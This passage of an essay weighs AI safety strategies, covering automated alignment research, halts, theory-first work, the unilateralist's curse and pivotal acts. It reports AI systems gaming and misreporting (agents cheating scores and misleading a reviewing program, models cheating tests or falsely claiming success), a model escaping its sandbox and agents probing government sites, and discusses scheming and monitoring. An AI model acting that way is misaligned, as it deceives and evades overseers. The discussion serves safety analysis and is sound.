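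Even for the two leading plans, success with the testable part is weak evidence that the rest would work. Suppose a verified firewall has a 95% chance of working if Safeguarded AI could eventually control a superintelligence, and a 90% chance if it could not. A working firewall would then raise the odds that it could by only about 6%, whereas a failure would halve them. A trial of QACI in a toy world would also be more informative if it failed, since the formula could pass there and still pick out the wrong thing in a universe like ours.

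## Is it true that no other strategy exists?

Most people who work on AI safety are not pursuing any of these five plans. Many are trying to get AI systems to do alignment research, others want to slow or stop AI development, and a few want to understand how minds work before anyone builds a more powerful one. The no-alternative argument holds only if all of this work is almost certain to fail.

### Four ways to survive

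A simple argument for doom has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes two ways each premise could be false.

| Survival story | What happens | A difficulty they see |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Nobody ever works out how to build AI that powerful | Money, talent and recent progress suggest that somebody will |
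| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each company and country gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have no goal that leads them to destroy us | They will compete with people for resources and control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Safety tools depend on fallible parts, and the risk has to stay very low for thousands of years |

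They compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but people survive if any one slice stops the danger. That gives a formula for the baseline chance:

baseline chance = 1 − (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o)

Here t, c, a and o are the chances that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each given that the ones before it have failed. If all four are 5%, the baseline is about 18.5%. For the baseline to stay below 1%, they must average no more than about 0.25%.

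The slices can fail together, which makes the later chances lower than they would be on their own. For example, an AI system with the wrong goals may also be good at hiding them, so if alignment fails, oversight is more likely to fail too. But even chances of 10%, 5%, 2% and 1% give a baseline of 17%, most of which comes from the 10% chance.

The baseline also depends on what counts as survival. Cappelen and colleagues count futures in which AI systems rule the world but leave people much freedom in their private lives. Someone who regards any permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe should use lower numbers. But alignment in their sense is easier to achieve than what most researchers aim for, because an AI system that is merely indifferent to us would be enough. Such a system might care only about mathematics, or leave for outer space. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this kind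 of alignment would last, since AI companies would build another system if the first was useless to them.

The unorthodox plans use the same four routes. QACI aims at alignment, Safeguarded AI aims at oversight, the honorable AI would enforce a ban, and intelligence enhancement needs a ban so that the children have time to grow up. So supporters of these plans have to show that an unorthodox plan would succeed on a route where ordinary efforts won't.

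### Handing the research to AI

AI-assisted alignment is the main strategy of the leading AI companies. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches how it could proceed.

1. Developers build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design safety tests. They check that these agents are not scheming, which means secretly pursuing a hidden goal.
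2. The agents and human researchers work out how to align a slightly more capable generation.
3. They combine their evidence into an overall estimate of the chance that the new generation is scheming. If the chance is low enough, the developer deploys it.
4. The new generation helps to align the next one, and humans hand over more of the research each time.

The hope is that if each step is small, every generation can do the research its successor requires. But taking small steps means taking more of them, and every one has to be sound.

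The strategy also depends on speeding up alignment research more than AI development. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) mentions a November METR study that found Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work at the old speed, and superintelligence needs six. If AI doubles the speed of both, superintelligence arrives after three years and alignment after five. For alignment to arrive first, AI would have to make alignment research more than 3.3 times as fast.

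Anthropic has begun to measure how well its models can do alignment research. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), it notes that frontier models already contribute to the development of their successors, and asks whether they could help align themselves. In a related experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The agents did better than human researchers, and the team concluded that automating this kind of research is "already practical".

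### Anthropic's test on ten failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried the idea on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, seeking power, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). Five agents at a time, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, write up a training method, and apply it to a small open model, which took about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's scores and build on the best methods.

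Each score combined three to five public tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how far the method closed the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour. They took the geometric mean of these results, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although the ordinary average would be 53%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

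The agents made progress on all ten failures, and their top method for each also helped on a test they had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues tried on larger models still worked, including on a model 4.7 times the size of the original. They also nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in longer conversations with an automated auditor.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

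The contest was uneven because the humans submitted an idea once and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The top score from that many attempts probably overstates how good the method is, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Even if all 150 had been equally good, noise alone would have put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The scoring rule may also have hurt the humans. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's other abilities scored above zero, and feedback might have shown a researcher which test was responsible. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the tests, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find. They don't treat it as a direct comparison.

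The agents mostly improved familiar methods. Of their proposals for reducing the habit of agreeing with users, 98% used the same basic approach, which was already prominent in the literature. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that a judge model rated as novel, the winning method for reducing power-seeking did much better in the audits, but the one for reducing agreement with users did worse. If alignment needs an idea that is missing from the literature, agents working this way might not find it.

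Another experiment came closer to the real plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on Sonnet 5's best dataset, which had about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% in the audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise that audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent check. The early version had also received some training relevant to alignment before the experiment.

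Chen and colleagues first called their study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. The study did not test failures that nobody has discovered, or ones that appear only after days of independent work. It also did not test whether the improvements survive lengthy further training on other tasks. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. That program and the one that confirmed the cheating both ran Claude Opus 4.8, as the agents did, and may share the agents' blind spots.

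### Why success would be hard to recognise

A pessimist can accept all of these results, because known failures with good tests are the easiest problems to hand over to AI agents. Bowkis and colleagues worry about research tasks that have no clear test and on which human judgement is unreliable, such as deciding how well results from a weak model apply to a much stronger one. They argue that even agents that aren't trying to sabotage the work could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

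Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI agents to be harder to find than mistakes by human researchers. If developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss. The agents may also make errors that no human would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Current models also misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

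Correct research can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. Ten studies then give reassuring results. Each study was certain to give that result if the model is honest, and had a 50% chance of giving it if the model is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on a false assumption and would have been reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, although no individual result was wrong. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but a mistaken judgement that a superintelligence is safe may be irreversible.

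Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible solutions. Developers could train agents on similar tasks with known answers and hope the skill carries over, but they would need a way to tell whether it had. Or they could use scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise work they could not judge unaided, often by dividing it into easier questions. Some of those questions will still require difficult judgement, and people would have to combine the answers without treating related evidence as independent. People can study these open problems now. For example, one team could hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another could try to find them with AI help.

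A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum rejects the strategy regardless of these details. The critic writes that companies that leave alignment to AI are admitting they can't solve it themselves, and that they plan to use a method with no track record on a problem of unknown difficulty, where failure would be catastrophic. The critic imagines NASA trying to reach the Moon in wooden rockets before anyone has invented metalworking, while its engineers report good progress because they have switched from maple to oak.

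The comparison is fair to the extent that we might learn little about hard failures from better scores on easy ones, but it is unfair because AI agents can already do some real research, whereas oak can't help anybody discover metal. The critic's general rule is also too strong to use in defense of an unorthodox plan, because it counts against QACI too. QACI would apply a method nobody has used to the same problem, and it has fewer results to show.

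### "Others would do it worse"

The critic thinks there is one respectable defence of AI-assisted alignment. A company could admit that its plan may kill everyone, but argue that if it stopped, another company would build superintelligence with even less care. The critic knew of nobody working directly on superintelligence or its alignment who had said this while doing that work.

This defence is similar to the no-alternative argument, and a simple example shows what it depends on. Suppose a careful company has a 30% chance of aligning a superintelligence and a careless one has a 10% chance. If both compete and each is equally likely to finish first, the chance of a good outcome is 20%. If the careful company stays out, either a halt allows better research and leads to a good outcome 60% of the time, or the careless company finishes first.

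| Chance of a halt if the careful company stays out | Good outcome if it stays out | Good outcome if it competes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 30% | 20% |

The table understates the case for competing by assuming that a company that competes can't help bring about a halt. A company could build AI and campaign for a halt at the same time, and building AI might give its warnings more weight. But the table also assumes that an extra competitor doesn't make anyone hurry, which favors competing. If competition reduced the two companies' chances to 20% and 5%, competing would produce a good outcome only 12.5% of the time. Staying out would then be better if it created more than a 5% chance of a halt.

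A company also has to know that it is more careful than its rivals. Every company can make this argument, but at most one can be the most careful. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI is therefore in a poor position to claim that the others would do worse.

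Competition can also reduce the difference in care that the defence relies on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. His company has adopted a 14-day wait, which UNN attributes to competition and investor pressure, though Amodei says the wait may get longer.

Anyone who sincerely relies on this defence should want everybody to slow down, because that would remove the need for the dangerous plan. The critic complains that companies never say so in their published roadmaps, which makes coordination harder. They came closer to saying it in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and Anthropic's Amodei asked for legislation. Neither company has called its own plan unacceptably dangerous.

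### Stopping or slowing down

MIRI's leaders responded to their pessimism by changing strategy. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of alignment research. It now seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. In late 2025, its researchers published a draft agreement under which the United States, China and other countries would limit the size of training runs, restrict some research and track AI chips.

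The companies began to make smaller concessions in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In September, Amodei called for slower development, warning that progress could outpace researchers' ability to understand and control AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he agreed, and Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes both his agreement and his later proposals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for "extreme caution", according to MyJoyOnline.

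OpenAI paused training again that month, after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months. The pause was short. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October, with the models disconnected from the internet.

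On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as writing that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make it work. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if safety had not improved enough by January.

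He also proposed federal laws. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) lists some of his principles. Companies would have to assess the risks before each training run and before a release, independent experts would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, and a regulator could block a model that was too dangerous.

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The limits would rise as safety measures improved. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to decide when a model has reached a limit. They warned that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned superintelligence, so their proposal doesn't depend on solving alignment. OpenAI also states in its principles that it expects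 that it will sometimes have to work with governments and competitors to solve serious safety problems before going further.

All of this is much less than a halt. Anthropic's smaller research projects have continued during its delay. If a company finished a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would still leave 76 days in which each model could help build its successor, while a 90-day wait would leave none. A company that stops alone may also just let its rivals catch up.

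### Could a real halt happen?

Cappelen and colleagues identify several obstacles to a ban. Most people don't agree that AI threatens humanity's survival, AI offers governments and companies enormous benefits, and each of them bears only a small part of the risk it creates. Even if every developer wanted to stop, none would want to stop first. The longer people wait, the more they will depend on AI, and the harder a ban will become.

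The disagreement about danger has narrowed since they wrote. They quote an older interview in which Amodei said there was no emergency yet, just "a line on a graph" that a few people believed in. By late 2026, he was asking for laws to control the pace of development, and AI agents had hacked several companies. OpenAI's pauses also show that a leading company can stop its most important work for weeks and survive, although OpenAI says the September pause did hurt its competitive position.

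Supporters of a halt can also point out that frontier training needs large numbers of specialised chips, which are scarce and very hard to make. Governments could monitor who has these chips and how they are used, which is much easier than policing something anybody can do at home. However, if researchers find ways to train powerful models with fewer chips, the limits will have to become stricter every year.

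Accidents may persuade people to act. Cappelen and colleagues cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended passenger airship travel, and nuclear accidents, which made reactors much harder to build. But cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody bans them. In their view, an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have avoided it by changing some detail. The accidents of 2026 meet the second condition better than the third. After OpenAI's agents misbehaved online, the company disconnected them and carried on.

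They also ask a lot of a ban by wanting it to last thousands of years. If a ban has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years, but only about a 1 in 600 million chance of lasting 1,000. Thirty years might be enough if people use the time to solve alignment. A ban that short is easier to sustain, but it is only part of a strategy, because its supporters still need something that would work by the time it ends.

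A halt may therefore be a long shot as well, but it differs from an unorthodox technical plan. Inspectors can check whether a country is complying, at least in large data centres, and even a partial slowdown gives researchers more time. A halt's chance of success depends mainly on politics, not on how hard alignment is, and visible alignment failures could make a halt more likely. Certainty that no alignment technique will work is therefore almost no evidence about whether governments will stop companies from building AI that would need one.

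### Understanding minds first

Some researchers think that human and AI researchers are mostly working on alignment without the theory they need. Wentworth describes his alternative in annual updates, most recently *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). He wants to understand abstraction, meaning how a mind can describe a complicated world with a few concepts. People could then find the concepts inside an AI system, choose one that describes what they want, and redirect the system's problem-solving towards it.

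His central example is gas in a box. Each time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their movement multiplies, so even a superintelligence soon loses track of them. Only a few facts remain useful for prediction, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. An alien or an AI system studying the gas would therefore have to use the same facts. If most important concepts are natural in this sense, people and AI systems will share many of them.

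Wentworth's main mathematical tool is the "natural latent". In the gas example, temperature is nearly a natural latent because it meets two conditions. Observers can estimate it from many parts of the box, and once they know it, they learn almost nothing more about one part by studying a distant one. According to his Telephone Theorem, information that travels a long way must be almost perfectly conserved, because small losses accumulate. A signal that loses a tenth of its content at every step has only about 0.5% left after 50 steps.

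Wentworth lists large gaps in the theory. It identifies what information matters but offers little guidance on how a mind should represent it, or how to find laws that connect high-level quantities, such as the gas laws. Researchers know even less about how patterns in the world end up inside a trained neural network, an area he describes as wide open.

One reader accused Wentworth of jumping from a few examples to a general theory. The reader saw little progress given how much time Wentworth seems to think is left, but admitted they had not followed his recent work closely. They also doubted that concepts like love and humour would be natural for a mind with a different design. That objection is more serious for alignment than any gap in the mathematics of gases, because human values probably depend on such concepts.

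Wentworth argues that trial and error works well in engineering mainly when theory has already narrowed the search. Anthropic's agents are a partial counterexample, because they reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour by trying hundreds of methods without a theory of minds. But the agents had good tests, and Wentworth expects researchers without theory to have trouble telling real progress from plausible rubbish. Bowkis and colleagues have similar concerns.

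Wentworth's work also does well on the earlier test of whether a step would be useful if the rest of the plan failed. He chose abstraction because he thinks many different plans get stuck on it, and he can check his mathematics on ordinary physical systems long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Its weakness is that the theory will probably be unfinished if superintelligence arrives within a few years, although he would then hand some of the work to AI.

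### What happened to the plan of 2024

In practice, people combine these strategies. In April 2026, a safety researcher asked in a series of LessWrong posts whether the AI safety community had already lost. The researcher began by describing how, two years earlier, many in the community had hoped to win. They would buy time through companies' promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. Meanwhile, they would use moderately powerful AI systems for research, with control methods that only had to work up to that level of power, and turn the research into technical and political solutions.

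The last step had received the least attention, and many people had expected to improvise it. A reader objected that this was one influential group's plan, and that others had been making different plans all along.

Several assumptions behind it turned out to be wrong. Many of the policy efforts failed, AI advanced quickly, and some ambitious research did not pay off. The researcher also thought that the community had tied itself so closely to Anthropic that it lost its independence, and that politics had become much less favourable in the United States and internationally.

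The researcher still did not think all was lost. Improvised alignment methods had worked somewhat better than expected, Anthropic seemed more likely to gain and keep a lead, and governments outside the United States might have more influence than people had assumed. Almost nobody wants to die because of misaligned AI, and the American public distrusts both AI and big technology companies.

Some of these hopes depend on each other. A lead for Anthropic helps only if Anthropic uses it to be careful, and its 14-day wait suggests that the pressure against doing so can be strong. Other developments since April have been more encouraging than the researcher had reason to expect. Companies have paused training several times and their leaders have asked for binding rules, although as of early December they did not have the federal law that Amodei wants.

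### What the claim can truthfully mean

The claim that no other strategy exists is literally false. The more careful claim that nobody has shown any other strategy would work is true, but nobody has shown that QACI or the honorable AI would work either, so it gives no reason to prefer them.

The no-alternative argument holds only if every other strategy has a negligible chance of working, even in combination with others, and nobody has good evidence for that. Suppose AI-assisted alignment has a 5% chance of working at the present pace and a 20% chance if development slows, and that a useful slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is then 9.5%, nearly double the 5% for the research alone.

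People who say that no other strategy exists often mean it conditionally. Leake, for example, said that QACI would be needed if alignment is hard. Perhaps nothing else would work in a world where alignment is extremely hard, AI continues to advance quickly and governments never act. A person can believe this and still think that such a world is unlikely. If there is a 30% chance that we live in such a world, and a plan would save 1% of such worlds, the plan adds at most 0.3 percentage points to the chance of survival. Any harm it does in the other 70% of cases counts against that.

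## Could the attempt make things worse, and who may decide?

In the gain formula, a single number, h, covered every way a plan could ruin a world that would otherwise have survived. Some of these harms begin when people start researching a plan or just tell others they intend to carry it out, while others are possible only if somebody carries it out.

### Kinds of harm

Research on a safety plan can speed up dangerous capabilities. This is most likely when the plan needs better control over what an AI system pursues, because companies can use the same knowledge to build stronger products. QACI, for example, needs a reliable way to make an AI system pursue an exact formula, and that method would work equally well with a formula for making money. The harm starts when somebody publishes or leaks the method, whether or not the rest of the plan works. Suppose each extra year before superintelligence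 adds 3 percentage points to the chance of survival. Research that brings superintelligence forward by four months then lowers that chance by one point, which is more than a plan can add if it has a 1% chance of saving a world that would otherwise be lost.

A plan can also discredit other work, especially if it sounds mad or sinister to outsiders. A private sketch does little damage unless it leaks. A well-publicised grant does more, because legislators may judge a whole field by its strangest project. A failed attempt to carry out the plan would do the most. Pessimists who hope for a halt to AI development have a lot to lose from such damage, since governments have to trust the people who ask for a halt. If there is a 10% chance of a halt, and half of all halts would lead to survival, a scandal that reduces that chance to 8% lowers the chance of survival by one percentage point.

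Any plan, even one that never gets beyond research, uses up researchers' energy and funders' goodwill. Someone who spends five years on a failed plan may be too exhausted or disillusioned to try again, and funders who have paid for several failures may refuse a better proposal.

Plans that work only for whoever acts first can provoke a race. Rivals react to such a plan before it succeeds, so the harm can begin as soon as they learn that someone intends to try it.

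Finally, some plans could lead to outcomes worse than extinction. An AI system that is indifferent to people might kill them, but it would have little reason to keep them alive and suffering. A system that cares about people in slightly the wrong way might keep them alive to suffer. The danger is greatest in plans that try to give an AI system something close to human values, or that let unknown parties choose its goals. QACI could go wrong in this way if the person at the desk were cruel, and Bostrom's cookie could if the wrong distant AIs supplied it. This harm could happen only if someone carried out the plan, not if they only wrote it down.

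### When safety work raises the eventual damage

Ordinary safety work may have a hidden cost too. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so she will die instead of breaking a few bones. A bystander who knows this should refuse. They argue that safety measures for AI may be like the chalk:

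1. A serious AI failure will certainly happen, meaning one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time of the first failure.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

The argument doesn't apply to most safety measures. Sterilising a scalpel, for instance, does not lead to more dangerous scalpels.

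An optimist can argue that failure isn't certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that destruction requires none of the great precision needed for near-perfect safety. AI could also help with safety, but even a brief period when the dangers outpaced the protections could be disastrous. They think efforts to limit the damage of a failure face the same obstacles, because damage is much harder to undo than to cause, like a ripple in a pond.

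Other critics argue that even if an AI catastrophe is inevitable, people should prevent smaller disasters before it. If a terrorist is going to blow up a village, a town and a city, and you can save only the village, you should save it, even though the first attack will then be a bigger one. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village, but they answer that nobody can be sure of a final AI catastrophe. A small disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a large one, and AI that seems safe might attract more money and bring the catastrophe sooner.

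Whether a safety measure helps depends heavily on how people would respond to an early failure. Suppose that without the measure, an early failure would kill 10,000 people, and governments would then have a 50% chance of bringing AI under control. With the measure, AI would become powerful enough to kill everyone but would have a 40% chance of staying safe. Humanity would be more likely to survive without the measure. If governments had only a 30% chance of bringing AI under control, the measure would improve humanity's chances.

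The incidents of 2026 suggest that the response to an AI disaster would be weak, since OpenAI soon resumed training after each pause. Those incidents killed nobody, and a disaster with 10,000 deaths would presumably cause more alarm. But allowing one to happen in the hope of a good response would be a terrible gamble.

The argument also has a limit that Cappelen and colleagues mention in a footnote. If there is a maximum amount of damage, the argument applies only until AI can cause it. After that, delaying a failure gives people more time without making the failure worse. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that extinction is the maximum, because an AI system might torture people instead of killing them.

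An argument that failure is certain doesn't justify dismissing ordinary alignment research in favour of an unorthodox plan, because the unorthodox plan would fail too, perhaps with a more powerful system.

### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning people can also do harm just because there are many of them. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider actions that any one of several people could take and that would affect everyone. If each person acts on their own judgement, the one who most overestimates the benefits decides for the rest. In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few could do little harm, imported one or two dozen, and their descendants destroyed huge areas of farmland.

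The curse doesn't require selfishness or a general bias in favour of acting. Suppose an action is truly worth −1, where zero means that it makes no difference, and each person's estimate of its value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A person goes ahead if their estimate is above zero, which happens 16% of the time. If N people judge independently and each has a chance p of going ahead, then

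chance that at least one goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With ten people, this is 82%.

| True value of the action | One person | Ten people | A hundred people |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 84% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| −1 | 16% | 82% | almost 100% |
| −2 | 2% | 21% | 90% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 13% |

The top row shows that a good action is unlikely to be missed when many people can act, and the other rows show the downside.

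The person who goes ahead with a drastic AI plan will often be the one with the lowest estimate of the baseline chance of survival. The plan in the earlier example, which rescues 1% of lost worlds and ruins 10% of the others, helps only if the baseline is below about 9%. Two of the five MIRI researchers in the earlier survey put it that low. If each of the five could carry out the plan alone, those two would have reason to do so. But at the group's average estimate of 20%, the plan lowers the chance of survival by 1.2 percentage points.

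Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways to do this.

- **Share information.** People can pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may remove the disagreement, but it is slow, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous to share.
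- **Adjust the estimate.** A person can ask what the action is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. In one version of their model, two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. With four people, this lowers the chance that somebody takes an action worth −1 from 50% to about 9%.
- **Defer in action.** People can keep their own opinion but follow the group's decision, or as Bostrom and colleagues put it, "comply in action, defy in thought". They can obey existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a vote would go their way.

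In the model, an action worth −1 has a 58% chance of being taken if any of five people can act alone, but only a 3% chance if a majority must approve it. Scientists have also waited for a group decision in practice. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its dangers, and they kept to this until a conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

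These figures assume that people's errors are independent. If everyone makes the same mistake, the chance of a harmful action stays at 16% however many people there are, even if they vote. People who work on AI safety often read the same arguments, so a vote among them might be less reliable than in the model.

The curse can also work in reverse, when one person can block something that needs everybody's agreement. A worldwide halt to AI development needs such agreement, so the company least worried about the danger can spoil it. Pessimists can therefore fairly say that AI companies are subject to the curse too. This supports rules that bind everyone, but it doesn't entitle pessimists to act alone.

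### When deference blocks good ideas

Most unorthodox ideas would lose a vote, including some of the best ones. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity, since mavericks whom most people opposed often brought about what we now regard as progress. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against doing so.

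They suggest that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also point out that people in the past were often too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. If so, conformity would have done harm even though the curse was real.

A LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that those other pressures still exist, since dissenters risk losing friends, money and promotion, and good new ideas are hard to find. The post recommends arguing about the specific harms of an action instead of appealing to a general principle. It lists several people who did great good alone, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov.

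These examples give little support to drastic AI plans, because none of the four risked everyone's life on a theory that nobody could check. Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, which a hospital could try for a month and then stop. Petrov, a Soviet officer, is famous for preventing a drastic action. In 1983 he judged that a warning of American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack.

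Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, explains when acting alone is acceptable. Suppose a researcher finds a molecule that might treat malaria, but a computer program flags possible side effects. The researcher should usually pass it on anyway, because later stages of drug development exist to find such problems. Markets and courts also let others correct people's mistakes. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where these protections are missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He says future AI belongs to all three groups.

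His reasoning supports freedom to study strange plans. Reviewers, funders and critics can still stop a bad plan after one person has spent a year on it, but it may be impossible to stop after launch. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly recommended thinking unilaterally and acting multilaterally. The exception is research that is dangerous to publish, because a single researcher can release it and nobody can take it back.

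### Pivotal acts

The sharpest dispute about acting alone is over pivotal acts, which are single drastic actions that would stop others from building dangerous AI. The honorable AI plan includes one, because the AI would have to destroy every rival project for a thousand years.

Yudkowsky made the case for pivotal acts in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster.

1. The chips that train AI are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker groups will become able to build a system that destroys the world. Two years after the leading group can do it, five others will be able to.
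2. If the strongest groups all agree to hold back, they only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software stops completely everywhere.
3. A careful group that builds a weak, safe system changes nothing, because somebody else will build a stronger one.
4. The careful group must therefore use its system to stop the others, and any system powerful enough to do that is dangerous.

His usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how much power such an act would need. He would accept a system that could carry out such a task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Accepting that risk would be monstrous if humanity were likely to survive anyway, but he thinks almost everyone will die otherwise.

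Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had criticised such plans in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022). He agrees that AI could cause extinction, and that one safe system won't protect people if others build unsafe ones. But he denies that the first company to build a safe system must stop the others itself. Long before it builds one, it could show its most alarming results to influential outsiders, who could help regulate everyone.

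Critch also thinks just planning a pivotal act does harm. The company would have to hire people willing to attack the rest of the world, and they would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions or trust one another. If they gained the power to act, they would feel pressure to use it before somebody stopped them. Rivals who heard about the plan would fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would hurry to gain that power first.

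Suppose a company has a 5% chance of getting into a position to carry out a pivotal act, and the act would lead to survival half the time. Without the plan, the chance of survival is 20%, but fear of the company makes its rivals hurry, which lowers that chance to 18% if the company never gets to act. The plan then slightly lowers the overall chance of survival, from 20% to 19.6%. If the chance without the plan is instead 2%, and the race lowers it to 1.8%, the plan raises the overall chance to 4.2%. So Critch's objection is strong for someone with moderate hopes of survival but much weaker for someone with almost none.

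One reader said the real disagreement was over whether governments can be persuaded, since people who expect to persuade them don't want pivotal acts. Those who do want pivotal acts have given up on persuasion, and the reader wrote that telling them humanity should do something doesn't help, because it isn't a plan.

Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down runaway AI and objects only to AI companies planning to do it by force. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), he suggested that many companies and governments could each build part of a shared defence, such as a more secure internet with devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. He thinks this would be safer because it would change the world one piece at a time.

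Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run these devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said plans sound less frightening when they are vague, which is why he talks openly about burning chips. His questions are fair, but his own proposal is vague too, since he doesn't name an act he would actually recommend.

Another commenter doubted that any group could carry out a pivotal act by surprise. The best estimate is that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, broke about 10% of the country's centrifuges, even though its makers knew exactly what equipment it would attack. A pivotal act would have to reach almost every rival. If it needed new machines, the group would spend months or years buying parts and fixing faults, and competitors and governments would notice. This is a good objection to a quick act by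 a system not far beyond human ability, but a much more capable system might find a method nobody has thought of.

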